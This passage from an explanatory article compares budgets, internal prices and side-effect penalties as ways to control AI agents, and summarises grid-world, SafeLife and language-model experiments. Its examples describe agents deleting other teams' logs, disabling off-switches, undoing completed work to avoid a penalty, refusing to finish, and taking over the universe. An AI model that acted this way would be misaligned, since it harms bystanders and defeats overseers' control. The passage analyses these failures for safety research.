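| GPT-4.1 mini with INTENT | 0% | 63.8% |
| GPT-5 nano, told its budget | 12.4% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 nano with INTENT | 0% | 76.0% |

INTENT never exceeded the budget because it also refused any single purchase that the agent couldn't afford. Other methods that enforced the budget never exceeded it either, but they solved fewer tasks, between 44.9 and 53.0 per cent with GPT-4.1 mini. The improvement in tasks solved therefore came partly from looking ahead. Because of its checks, INTENT used about 1.7 times as many tokens with GPT-4.1 mini as the agent did with no cost information, and 2.4 times as many with GPT-5 nano. These extra tokens didn't count against the budget, which covered only tool purchases.

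Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, trained agents to keep to a budget. They used two sizes of the Qwen3.5 language model and two simulated settings: a simple grid-based game and a set of everyday apps that the agent operates by writing code. After every turn, the agents read how much of their budget remained. The budget limited steps, calls to the apps or tokens, and a separate agent learned to manage each kind.

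The researchers compared eleven ways of rewarding the agents. The simplest budget-based reward, Gate, gave 1 for succeeding within the budget and 0 for anything else. Gate-Neg gave −1 for any overrun, even if the agent completed the task. Linear-Mag let agents exceed the budget but subtracted up to half a point in proportion to the overrun, so an agent that succeeded 20 per cent over budget still earned 0.9.

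Before this training, the larger model completed 37 per cent of the app tasks within a 36-step budget, and the smaller one 19 per cent. The better budget-based rewards raised both the success rate within budget and the share of runs that stayed within budget. Dual, a reward that penalised both the size of an overrun and how often the agent overspent at that budget, had the smallest average gap to the best method, at 2.9 percentage points. The average gap was 3.3 points for Gate and 14 for Linear-Mag. Gate-Neg generally produced the fewest overruns, but its average gap was 6 points, perhaps because its agents became too cautious near the limit.

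The distinction between average and strict limits also affected the design of Dual. If a single average limit covers many budgets, an agent can exceed the tight ones and compensate by staying under the generous ones. Lamb and colleagues therefore limited the rate of overruns separately at each budget.

Stopping agents at the limit during training worked less well than letting them overspend for no reward, and trailed the best method by 7.6 points, probably because an agent stopped at the limit is never trained on what to do beyond it. No method prevented all overruns, and the researchers conclude that a strict budget still needs a cutoff. They trained most of their agents only once per method, so small differences in the ranking may not hold up in repeated runs.

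The training also changed how many app calls the agents made per step. Agents trained with three of the budget-based rewards made about 1.9 calls per step when they had only 10 steps, compared with 1.5 or 1.6 when they had 32. Agents trained on task success alone made about one. Combining calls saves steps, but the agent doesn't see the result of one call before making the next, so it has less chance to notice a mistake before repeating it. Because an agent can make several calls in one step, a limit on steps only loosely limits its effects on the world.

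### The missing test of harm to others

The experiments above report tokens, money, overruns and completed tasks. A search of research preprints found no experiment that measured harm to third parties with and without an allowance, but the search was too brief to rule one out.

The closest study was *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), which examined agents that do each other favours outside the workflow their designers intended, and the harm that can follow. It varied the agents' instructions, not their allowances. When agents were instructed to edit only what their own task required, the favours stopped, and the agents in charge of the shared resources still completed all their tasks. Telling agents to send requests only to an administrator was less reliable, because the agents in charge still acted on requests they saw in a shared channel.

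An experiment on allowances could borrow most of its design from Nabi and colleagues. The agents would work on a machine that also held other people's files. At each limit, the experimenters would count both the programs repaired and the files damaged.

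## Planning with an internal price

An allowance gives an agent no reason to save what it is allowed to use. Suppose again that the company blocks the deletion of logs, and that the database agent has 500 computing hours. It launches the parallel jobs, which take 490 hours more than the full copy and bring the principal one extra point. An internal price discourages this by charging the agent for every hour. The agent chooses the plan with the highest value of

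benefit − price × cost

Under an allowance, it would choose the plan with the highest benefit among those that satisfy

cost ≤ limit

Cost here means whatever the account records, which for now is computing hours. At a price of 0.05 points per hour, the 500 jobs score 10 − 25 = −15, the full copy scores 9 − 0.5 = 8.5 and the night rebuild scores 6 − 0.2 = 5.8. The agent makes the full copy because it scores highest, and it would do the same with a limit of 10 hours.

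### The price a limit implies

The two methods often agree because a limit that restricts the agent implies a price. In another invented example, an agent corrects errors in a set of records, and *h* hours of work are worth 12*h* − *h*² points to its principal. Each hour adds less than the one before, and work beyond six hours does more harm than good. With a limit of 4 hours, the agent uses all four, and the benefit is then still rising by 4 points per hour. This rate, the gain from a little more budget, is the price that the limit implies. If the principal removes the limit and charges 4 points per hour instead, the agent maximises 8*h* − *h*² and again stops at four hours. A limit of 8 hours would imply a price of zero, since the agent stops at six anyway.

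Mathematicians call this implied price a Lagrange multiplier. Everett (1963), in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, showed that one direction of the link always holds. Whatever plan the agent chooses at a given price is also the best plan under a limit equal to that plan's cost. If another plan had a higher benefit and cost no more, it would have scored higher at that price, and the agent would have chosen it. This argument works for any set of plans.

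Some designs charge only for what the agent uses beyond its limit, and the form of the charge affects whether the agent stays within that limit. If the charge is 4 points or more for each hour over the limit of four, the record-correcting agent stops at exactly four hours. If the charge is the square of the overrun times a coefficient, it is close to zero for a very small overrun, so the agent always overruns a little. It works for 5 hours with a coefficient of 1 and for 4.2 hours with a coefficient of 9. *CSPO* (2026) notes that smooth charges like this generally hold an agent exactly to its limit only as the coefficient grows without bound, and that large coefficients can make an agent overly cautious.

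### Plans that no price selects

Converting a limit into a price is less reliable. Brooks and Geoffrion (1966), in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*, point out that for many practical problems no price reproduces the limit. This can happen whenever the agent chooses from a list of separate plans.

Suppose the night rebuild were worth 3 points instead of 6, with log deletion still blocked. An agent with a limit of 4 hours would choose it, because nothing else within the limit is worth more than 0. No price would make the agent choose it, because the price would have to be below 0.75 for the agent to prefer the rebuild to doing nothing, and above 1 for the agent to prefer it to the full copy. Instead, the agent switches from making the full copy to doing nothing as the price rises past 0.9.

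If plans are plotted on a graph of benefit against cost, a price can select only those that would touch a string stretched over the top of the points. The string runs from doing nothing to the full copy and passes above the 3-point rebuild, so no price can select the rebuild.

Brooks and Geoffrion note that the difficulty disappears if the agent may choose at random. It could make the full copy 40 per cent of the time and otherwise do nothing, which would use 4 hours and earn 3.6 points on average. That is better for the principal than the night rebuild, but it stays within the limit only on average, since the agent uses 10 hours whenever it makes the full copy.

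### Finding the price

A principal who has a limit in mind can let software search for the matching price. In the standard method, which *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, the price tends to rise while the agent exceeds the limit and to fall while it stays below. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) changes the price more slowly than the agent's behaviour, so that the agent has time to respond. A simple version of the rule is

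new price = old price + step × (cost − limit)

with the price never falling below zero. Take the original night rebuild, worth 6 points, with a limit of 10 hours, a starting price of zero and a step of 0.00001. The agent first launches the 500 jobs, which overrun the limit by 490 hours, so the price rises to 0.0049. That is enough to make it switch to the full copy, which takes exactly 10 hours, and the price stays where it is. But the other teams have already lost 60 hours of work to the first attempt. The method learns from overruns, so it is much safer in a simulation.

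If no price reproduces the limit, the search for one never settles. With the 3-point rebuild and a limit of 4 hours, the price would hover around 0.9 while the agent alternated between the full copy and doing nothing. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe a similar problem with an agent that must spend at least a third of its time watching each of two regions. If the agent earns a fixed reward for time in each region, it has no reason to visit the one with the lower reward, and if the rewards are equal, it has no reason to visit both. They solve this by continually adjusting the rewards while the agent works, raising the reward for whichever region it has neglected. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the agent then meets both requirements in the long run and otherwise does nearly as well as possible.

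The alternative is to try one fixed price after another. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, show how laborious this can be when each attempt means training a neural network from scratch. In one case, at least half of a network's parameters had to be zero, and finding a suitable price took seven training runs. In another, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70 per cent. They tried 20 prices spread over six orders of magnitude, of which the 14 lowest fell well short of the target and the six highest overshot to 75 per cent or more. When the price adjusted itself, training reached the target with 15 of the 20 step sizes they tried. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a fixed price that worked.

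Ramirez and colleagues also argue that prices make it harder to hold anyone to account. People can check whether an agent stays within a limit, and they can see when the limit is relaxed. Lowering a price also relaxes the requirement, but it can pass for routine tuning. In the database example, the other teams could easily check a promise that the agent will use at most 10 hours, but could do little with a promise that it applies a price of 0.05 points per hour. Ramirez and colleagues still prefer a price when a principal merely wants less of something and no particular threshold makes sense.

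### When a costlier plan wins

When nobody knows the right price or the right limit, the usual practice is to start with a high price and lower it until the agent does something useful. *Low impact agency* (2023) notes that the agent does nothing if the price is too high, and may cause the damage the price was meant to prevent if it is too low. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, warn that a principal who lowers the price in fixed steps might go straight from a price that is too high to one that is too low, without trying a good price in between.

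TurnTrout (2020), in *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?*, works out when this can be ruled out. (TurnTrout is the pen name of Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher.) He describes the agent's caution by an exchange rate *R*, which is 1 divided by the price. A price of 0.05 points per hour is an *R* of 20 hours per point. The agent maximises

benefit − cost / *R*

so a small *R* makes it cautious and a large *R* makes it bold. If one plan costs more than another and also brings a larger benefit, the agent prefers it once

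*R* > extra cost / extra benefit

His example is a choice of odd jobs. Mowing a lawn takes one hour and pays $20, tending a garden takes one hour and pays $15, and a newspaper route takes four hours and pays $45. Tending the garden is never the best choice, since it takes as long as mowing and pays less. The newspaper route pays $25 more than mowing for three more hours of work, so it is the better choice only for someone who values an hour at less than $25/3 (about $8.33), which is an *R* of 3/25 hours per dollar. Someone who values an hour at $10 gains $10 by mowing and only $5 by delivering newspapers, even though the route pays an average of $11.25 an hour.

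The newspaper route looks worse once mowing is an option because mowing already provides the easiest $20. TurnTrout proves that whenever a rise in *R* moves the agent to a better plan, the plans it would reach later look less attractive compared with the new plan than they did compared with the old one. Good plans with low internal costs therefore help delay the agent's move to plans with higher ones.

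### Lowering the price without reaching a catastrophe

TurnTrout uses the same rule to measure the gap between acceptable plans and catastrophic ones. Suppose benefits run from 0 to 1, and acceptable plans have benefits between 0.4 and 0.7. Doing nothing costs 0, and costs are scaled so that no acceptable plan costs more than 1. Suppose also that every catastrophe costs at least 10 on this scale.

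The best acceptable plan is worth at least 0.3 more than any plan that falls short of the acceptable range, and costs at most 1 more. By the exchange-rate rule, the agent prefers it to all such plans once *R* passes 1/0.3, or about 3.3. A catastrophe is worth at most 1 more than doing nothing and costs at least 10 more, so the agent cannot prefer it until *R* reaches 10. The lowest *R* at which the agent could choose a catastrophe is therefore at least three times the *R* at which it first chooses an acceptable plan.

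A principal who starts well below 3.3 and doubles *R* after each attempt will then always try a value between 3.3 and 6.7, where the agent does an acceptable job and a catastrophe is still impossible. The margin is wider than this, because by then the agent is comparing a catastrophe with an acceptable plan instead of with doing nothing. A catastrophe costs at least 9 more than the acceptable plan and is worth at most 0.6 more, so the agent would choose it only if *R* were at least 15, or 4.5 times as high as 3.3.

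The result is useful because the principal needs only a few estimates about acceptable plans and catastrophes, not a list of every plan. Each estimate can be wrong, and TurnTrout accepts that they will be informal.

The rule gives a ratio between two values of *R* but no safe starting value. If acceptable plans become possible at an *R* of 0.01 and catastrophes at 0.1, a team that starts at 1 because it sounds modest is already at ten times the value that allows a catastrophe. TurnTrout suggests starting with the impact of making a single paperclip and increasing *R* by that amount each time. This is safer, but it may take a great many attempts.

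The factor of ten depends entirely on how well the cost measure separates catastrophes from ordinary work, and that separation may not last. Arbital describes an AI that has a simple model of the world during training, in which most actions affect very little. Later it learns that everything it does slightly disturbs every particle it can reach. If the measure counts all those disturbances, every plan has the same maximum cost, so the cost no longer affects which plan the agent chooses. The agent then maximises benefit alone, and its good behaviour during training would not have revealed the problem.

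*The spread of acceptable plans.* It may seem odd that safety should depend on acceptable plans differing in benefit by 0.3. Suppose they span only 0.40 to 0.45, and the agent has three plans besides doing nothing:

| Plan | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Not quite good enough | 0.39 | 0 |
| Acceptable | 0.45 | 1 |
| Catastrophe | 1 | 10 |

As *R* rises, the catastrophe overtakes the inadequate plan at 10/0.61, or about 16.4, before the acceptable plan would at 1/0.06, or about 16.7. The agent therefore switches directly from a harmless but inadequate plan to a catastrophe, however gradually *R* increases. The catastrophe still costs ten times as much as the acceptable plan, but the acceptable plan adds too little benefit for the agent to choose it at any price.

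In this case, any limit from 1 to just under 10 would allow the acceptable plan and rule out the catastrophe, however the benefits are spread. TurnTrout nevertheless prefers prices, because they tend to delay catastrophes longer and because they reflect diminishing returns. In the example, a price does delay the catastrophe until *R* reaches 16.4, compared with 10 under a limit, but this doesn't help a principal who still has no acceptable plan by then.

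### Outbidding the price

Donald Hobson, commenting on TurnTrout's post, objected that a large enough benefit outweighs any price. He imagined a plan with an impact of 10^50 and a benefit of 10^1000, which probably involves taking over the universe. At any ordinary price, subtracting the impact hardly changes the plan's score, so Hobson preferred a limit on impact. TurnTrout replied that benefit in his analysis can never exceed 1, and that there are theoretical reasons to avoid limits, which he did not explain there. He agreed that his safety rule is simpler for limits.

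The reply works if the benefit is bounded. With benefits between 0 and 1, a plan that costs more than *R* has a negative score, which is worse than doing nothing, so the price also acts as a limit of *R*. In the database example, where no plan is worth more than 10 points, a price of 0.1 per hour guarantees the agent never uses more than 100 hours.

The bound has to be set carefully, though. Hobson's numbers could be rescaled to run from 0 to 1 by giving the universe-sized plan a 1 and ordinary success a 0.001. Acceptable plans would then be clustered near 0, and the margin between them and the catastrophe would vanish. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) had already proposed a bounded benefit for the reason Hobson raises, and added that the agent should be able to get close to the maximum easily. An agent that can score 0.95 by filling one cauldron has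 at most 0.05 to gain from anything more ambitious.

### The database under a computing price

With log deletion possible again, the database agent has all five of its original plans. Its choice depends on the price of a computing hour as follows:

| Price per hour (points) | Plan the agent chooses | Benefit to the principal (points) | Hours of work lost by other teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.002 | Launch 500 parallel jobs | 10 | 60 |
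| About 0.002 to 0.11 | Rebuild on a full copy | 9 | 2 |
| About 0.11 to 8 | Delete another team's logs | 8 | 20 |
| Above 8 | Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

As the price rises, the agent first switches from the 500 jobs to the full copy at 1/490 of a point per hour, because the jobs earn one more point but take 490 more hours. It switches to deleting the logs at 1/9, because the full copy earns one more point than deletion but takes nine more hours. Deletion earns 8 points for one hour, so it remains worthwhile until the price reaches 8. The agent never chooses the night rebuild, just as under a computing limit.

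These are the same four plans, in the same order, that the agent chose as its computing limit tightened. Raising the price from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the other teams' loss from 2 hours to 20.

The cautious method of starting with a high price makes matters worse here. If the principal starts above 8 and gradually lowers the price, the agent will do nothing at first and then delete the logs, because that is the first plan that gets any results. The database is then faster and the principal has gained 8 points, so the principal has no obvious reason to keep lowering the price until the agent makes the full copy. TurnTrout's rule doesn't prevent this, because it works only if the harmful plan takes ten times as much computing as the full copy, and deleting the logs takes a tenth as much.

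If the company blocks the deletion, the same method works well. The agent does nothing while the price is above 1.5 points per hour. As the principal lowers the price further, the agent first chooses the night rebuild, the one useful plan that harms nobody, and switches to the full copy only when the price falls to 0.5.

Lindner and colleagues give an example in which the priced quantity seems much closer to the harm. An AI system runs a chemical plant with a price on each unit of waste mass. Some waste products, such as oxygen, are harmless, and others are toxic. The system looks for a reaction with high output and little waste, and may well settle on one whose waste is small in mass but mostly poisonous. A high enough price shuts the plant down, and any lower price leaves the risk of a toxic release. A limit on the mass of waste would have the same fault, since a kilogram of poison would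 count for less than a tonne of oxygen.

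## Budgets counted in side effects instead of resources

A principal could also charge the database agent for the hours of work that other teams lose, instead of the computing hours it uses. With all five plans available, including the deletion of logs, the agent then chooses as follows:

| Limit on lost hours | Price per lost hour (points) | Plan the agent chooses | Benefit to the principal (points) | Hours of work lost by other teams |
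|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 or more | Below about 0.017 | Launch 500 parallel jobs | 10 | 60 |
| 2 to under 60 | About 0.017 to 1.5 | Rebuild on a full copy | 9 | 2 |
| Under 2 | Above 1.5 | Rebuild the index at night | 6 | 0 |

The jobs earn one more point than the full copy but take 58 more hours from the other teams, so the agent stops choosing them at a penalty of 1/58 of a point per hour. It stops choosing the full copy at 1.5 points per hour, because the copy earns 3 more points than the night rebuild and takes 2 more hours. The agent never chooses to delete the logs, since the full copy earns more and does less harm, so nobody had to foresee the deletion and block it.

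Tightening a limit on side effects can never increase the harm. If the agent's current plan breaks the new limit, its replacement must do less harm to the other teams. Raising the penalty for side effects can't increase the harm either. With computing hours, a tighter limit or a higher penalty can increase it.

All of this relies on the last column of the table, which the example simply supplies. A real agent would have to predict, before acting, how many hours strangers will lose, and many harms don't come in hours at all. Researchers have therefore tried to measure something less direct, namely how much the agent changes the world, whether or not anybody minds. Most of their proposals have the form

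score = reward − price × deviation from the baseline

and differ in how they measure the deviation and which baseline they use.

### Three measures of change

Armstrong and Levinstein give the agent the score

*U* = *u* − *μR*

where *u* is the benefit of the task, *R* is a penalty for changing the world and *μ* is the price. Their baseline is the world in which nobody ever managed to switch the AI on. To make that world a real possibility, they imagine sending the start signal along a wire that passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The agent compares the future it expects if the signal got through with the future it would expect if the gas had blocked it.

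To avoid counting every disturbed particle, Armstrong and Levinstein describe each world by millions or billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. In one version, the penalty is the largest difference that the AI makes to the probability of any combination of values:

*R* = max |P(values, if the AI is on) − P(values, if the AI is off)|

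Suppose, to simplify, that the only quantity is whether another team misses its Friday deadline. If the chance of a miss is 5 per cent with the database agent off and 60 per cent after it deletes the logs, *R* is 0.55. Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal is theoretical. They hope that with enough quantities, no AI could gain great power without disturbing some of them.

*Relative reachability* measures how much the agent has put out of reach. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define it as an average over all *N* states that the world could be in:

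deviation = (1/*N*) × Σ max(reachability from the baseline − reachability from the current state, 0)

In the simplest version, the reachability of a state is 1 if the agent could still reach it and 0 if it couldn't. In the discounted version, reachability shrinks a little with every step the agent would need to get there.

Their Box world, a small grid on which a box stands between the agent and its goal, shows why the average matters. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it gets stuck for good. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right and can still push it back. A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent can restore the original state exactly, gives both routes the maximum penalty of 1, because even after pushing the box back from the right, the agent ends up on the other side of it. Relative reachability averages over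 all states. In an invented example with 20 possible states, if the push to the right put 2 of them out of reach and the push into the corner put 15 out of reach, the penalties would be 0.1 and 0.75.

*Attainable utility preservation* replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of extra goals that it doesn't pursue. For each extra goal, the agent estimates a value *Q*, the total reward it could collect for that goal if it took a given action now and did its best from then on. It compares this with the *Q* for doing nothing now:

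penalty = Σ |*Q*(action) − *Q*(doing nothing)|

The agent's score for the action is then

reward − *λ* × penalty / scale

where *λ* is the price. The scale is usually the sum of the *Q* values for doing nothing, so that the units of the extra goals don't matter.

Suppose the agent in the Box world has two extra goals, standing in the top corner and having the box against the left wall, and could earn 10 points for either if it did nothing now. If pushing the box to the right leaves 9 and 8 points attainable, the penalty is 3, or 0.15 after dividing by the scale of 20. If pushing it into the corner leaves 9 and 0, the penalty is 11, or 0.55 after scaling.

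The extra goals don't have to resemble anything people want, and Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random. They reason that if an action makes many arbitrary goals harder to achieve, as smashing expensive equipment would, it probably also harms whatever the designer forgot to mention.

Relative reachability, as defined above, penalizes only losses, while attainable utility preservation penalizes any change in what the agent could achieve. Turner and colleagues penalize gains with the off-switch in mind. If the agent expects somebody to switch it off, disabling the switch leaves it able to do more, so a measure that counts only losses would not penalize this.

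Neither measure counts hours of lost work, which can matter a lot, as the database example shows. Suppose that half of all possible states include the other team's logs. Deleting the logs permanently makes those states unreachable, for a relative reachability penalty of 0.5. The 500 parallel jobs run for an hour each and then free the machines, so they make no state permanently unreachable, and the simplest version of the measure gives them no penalty. With a discount of 1 per cent per hour, the delay adds a penalty of about 0.01. The deletion's penalty is then 50 times that of the jobs, although the other teams lose 60 hours to the jobs and only 20 to the deletion. If the penalty for the full copy is close to zero, the agent launches the jobs whenever each unit of penalty deducts less than about 100 points.

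### Choosing a baseline

If the baseline is the state of the world when the agent starts work, the agent can be penalized for changes it didn't cause. In Krakovna and colleagues' Sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, who eats it when it arrives. The agent's only task is to reach a goal square. The meal can't be undone, so it counts as a deviation from the baseline even though the agent had no part in it. The agent can avoid the penalty by taking the dish off the belt. A database agent with this baseline would similarly have a reason to stop other teams from editing their own records.

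Comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted removes this motive, because the person eats the sushi in that world too. But it creates a motive to undo good work. In the Vase world, a vase on a conveyor belt will fall off the end and break unless the agent lifts it off, which earns a reward. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the intact vase counts as a deviation and adds a penalty at every later step. Once the agent has its reward, it can stop these penalties by putting the vase back on the belt. A database agent that had already collected its 9 points could likewise improve its score by making the database slow again.

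Turner and colleagues' solution is the *stepwise inaction* baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. The agent is penalized once for lifting the vase and not for leaving it safe afterwards, so it gains nothing by putting it back. However, this baseline can miss delayed effects. When an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole, and by the time it breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at that step. To catch such effects, the agent has to simulate what would follow from each action if it then did nothing more, which requires a good model of the world.

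People sometimes want an agent to undo its effects. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, which lets in a wind that will knock over a vase. With the stepwise baseline and simulation, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door behind it does not reduce the penalty. With the older inaction baseline, closing the door would reduce it. They conclude that the agent should undo the effects of steps it took along the way, such as opening the door, but not the results of the task. They found that existing baselines encourage both kinds of undoing or neither. For tasks with a definite goal, they suggest using a diagram of cause and effect to work out which later events follow from the goal, and forbidding the agent to interfere with those events.

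Doing nothing can also be dangerous. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent driving on a motorway will probably crash if it stops acting. Krakovna and colleagues add that on a winding road, an agent whose side effects are compared with doing nothing would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash in the baseline would have spilled it anyway. For continuous jobs like driving, the baseline has to describe a safe way to continue, and somebody who knows the job has to write it.

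### The grid-world experiments of 2018 and 2019

Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of measures and baselines on an agent that learned by playing each grid world 10,000 times. They repeated each test 20 times and rated the result from 0 (the harmful behaviour) to 1 (the best possible), using a score that the agent never saw. The results for discounted relative reachability, charging only for losses, were:

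| World | No penalty | Starting state | Never acted | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| Sushi | 0.8 | 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| Vase | 0.98 | Good | 0 | Good |

In the Sushi and Vase worlds, the agent with no penalty mostly behaved well, and the penalty caused the harm when its baseline was wrong. The experiment also favoured the measures, because the researchers tried eight penalty weights in each world and kept the one with the best hidden score. Someone using an agent outside the laboratory has no such score for choosing the weight.

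Turner and colleagues used five grid worlds, each with one possible side effect: trapping a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, or blocking a pallet that was on its way to somebody. Attainable utility preservation, with 30 random extra goals and a perfect model of the world, achieved the best outcome in all five. An agent with no penalty failed in the first three. Changing one part of the design at a time showed what each part contributed:

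- With the starting state as the baseline, the agent blocked the pallet and disabled the off-switch.
- With the never-acted baseline, it put the vase back on the belt.
- When it paid only for losses, it disabled the off-switch.

In the crate world, five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect. This supports the idea that unrelated goals often depend on the same things, at least in a world with a few dozen states.

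The same experiment shows how a penalty can stop useful work. Reaching the goal square ended the run, after which the agent could achieve none of its extra goals. The penalty for finishing therefore equalled the scale, and the agent's score for finishing was 1 − *λ*. When *λ* was above 1, the agent did better by never finishing.

### SafeLife

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used a much larger test, SafeLife. This video game is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent moves through the grid and earns rewards for creating grey cells or removing red ones. Green patterns also grow there but don't affect its reward. The researchers scored side effects by comparing the green patterns at the end with what they would have been without the agent. Disturbing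 one pattern adds about 4 to the side-effect score.

SafeLife has billions of states, too many for relative reachability to compare them all. The agent had a single extra goal, which a neural network produced by compressing the views from a period of random wandering into one number. Compared with the same learning method without a penalty, the results were:

| Task | Side effects | Reward |
|---|---|---|
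| Create cells, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Create cells, with more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove cells, easy version | About 75% | About the same |

These results are encouraging but uneven. A simpler penalty, applied to every cell that differed from its starting state, caused fewer side effects than the new method in the second and fourth tasks but earned less reward. In the third task, where the world changed on its own, the agent with the simpler penalty wandered and usually earned no reward.

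Turner and colleagues also varied the price in the easy version of the cell-creating task:

| Final price | Side-effect score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.25 | 31.4 |
| 0.1 | 2.19 | 30.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 12.1 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.0 |

The lowest penalty removed almost half the side effects and reduced the agent's reward by 2 per cent. Raising the penalty to 0.5 removed more than half of the remaining side effects, but the reward also fell by about 60 per cent. At the highest penalty, the agent stopped moving.

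Two other findings make the method look less reliable. Most of the tests used the same eight worlds the agent had trained in. When every run used a new world, the best setting reduced side effects by only about a fifth while keeping the reward the same. Extra goals had helped in the small grids, but here the reward fell to 9.6 with four of them and to 0.2 with eight, which surprised the researchers.

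### A version for language-model agents

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt attainable utility preservation to agents built on language models. They replace the extra goals with overseers, which are smaller language models that rate each action the agent is considering. The penalty adds up the differences between these ratings and the ratings of a cautious baseline action:

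penalty = Σ |rating of the action − rating of the baseline action|

The price adjusts after each step, by much the same rule as the self-adjusting prices described earlier, so that the long-run rate of harm settles at or below a target the principal has chosen.

They tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games that tracks ethical violations such as stealing and betrayal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the game, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 rated its options for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The baseline was whichever available action involved the fewest violations. In one game, over ten runs of 100 steps each, the results were:

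| Target for avoidable violations | Actual rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |

The loosest target cut violations by about two fifths with no visible loss of reward. Under the strictest target, the agent earned little more reward than it would have by always taking the baseline action. Rewards varied a lot between runs, so small differences mean little. In a second experiment, on software repair, the rate of bad outcomes also stayed close to the target.

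The designers of this method tell the overseers which kinds of harm to look for, so it no longer aims to measure side effects without specifying what matters. It also requires feedback after each step on whether the agent did harm. In the game, another copy of Sonnet counted the violations, but a car rental firm's customers may take days to notice that their bookings are gone. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that reliable reports of harm are often scarce, and that a method for controlling a long-run rate is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. A 5 per cent target allows harm on one step in twenty, and that step could be a deletion like the one at PocketOS.

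### Objections and replies

*Ordinary side-effect measures penalize good changes as much as bad ones.* Lindner and colleagues imagine that the AI running their chemical plant finds a free way to capture carbon dioxide. The AI should use it, but such a measure would discourage it from doing so. A commenter on TurnTrout's forum post introducing attainable utility preservation asked why accidentally helping the extra goals should be as bad as accidentally hurting them.

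Penalizing only losses would solve this, but agents penalized that way disabled their off-switches. TurnTrout argues for penalizing gains too, on the grounds that seeking power is the worst tendency of goal-driven agents and that an agent that gains power can achieve more. Another commenter replied that this could cripple the agent. A button that ends the run might be a supervisor's off-switch, which the agent should leave alone, or an obstacle, which it should remove. The change in the agent's abilities is the same in both cases, so the measure can't distinguish them.

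Lindner and colleagues suggest giving different changes different weights. Somebody then has to supply the weights, or the agent has to learn them from people. Designers had hoped a general measure would spare them much of this work.

Small changes can do serious harm. If an agent tells an employer about a worker's illness, it breaks nothing and can still do almost everything it could before. Attainable utility preservation measures the agent's ability to achieve goals rather than the worker's, so it might penalize the disclosure very little if its extra goals are chosen at random.

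The opposite error is also possible, because trivial actions can have enormous consequences. In an example from Armstrong and Levinstein, an AI makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. He votes for Alice, partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits, and she wins. They don't think this should count as a large impact, since all sorts of minor events could have swung the result. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent may alter the weather by moving around, which hardly matters unless it causes a hurricane. If the measure counts harmless changes in the weather as large, along with hurricanes, a heavy penalty stops the agent from moving at all, and a light one may let it cause the hurricane.

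Armstrong and Levinstein address this by comparing probabilities instead of outcomes. If nobody could have predicted the effect of the apricots, Alice's chance of winning was the same whether the AI was on or off, and the penalty is zero. Lindner and colleagues consider this promising, though they knew of no working version. Comparing probabilities avoids penalizing the agent for effects it can't foresee, but a more capable agent foresees more, so more of its ordinary actions incur large penalties. Leaving such indirect effects out of the measure would be worse, because a capable agent could then use them on purpose.

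*A safe measure may leave nothing useful to do.* A commenter pointed out that a penalty fixed at 1.01, just high enough to prevent the agent from doing anything, would meet all but one of TurnTrout's requirements for a good measure. The commenter thought it hard for any measure to be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let the agent do useful work. Armstrong and Levinstein raise a similar worry about their own proposal. News that an AI had done something might affect economic policy or the development of later AIs. If so, every useful action would have a large impact, and no penalty could keep the agent safe while letting it do useful work.

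One proposal is to exempt the effect that people want from the impact penalty. Suppose an asteroid is heading for Earth and two AIs each work out one of the two coordinates needed to aim a laser at it. Each AI is penalized only for its impact in worlds where the other is off. In those worlds the laser misses because it lacks the other coordinate, so supplying a correct one has little impact. Both AIs therefore supply correct coordinates, and the laser hits the asteroid. This fails if either AI can see that the other is on.

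SafeLife provides some evidence against the strongest form of the objection, since the agent with the lowest penalty did nearly all of its task with about half the side effects. But no penalty in that test eliminated the side effects while leaving the agent with any reward.

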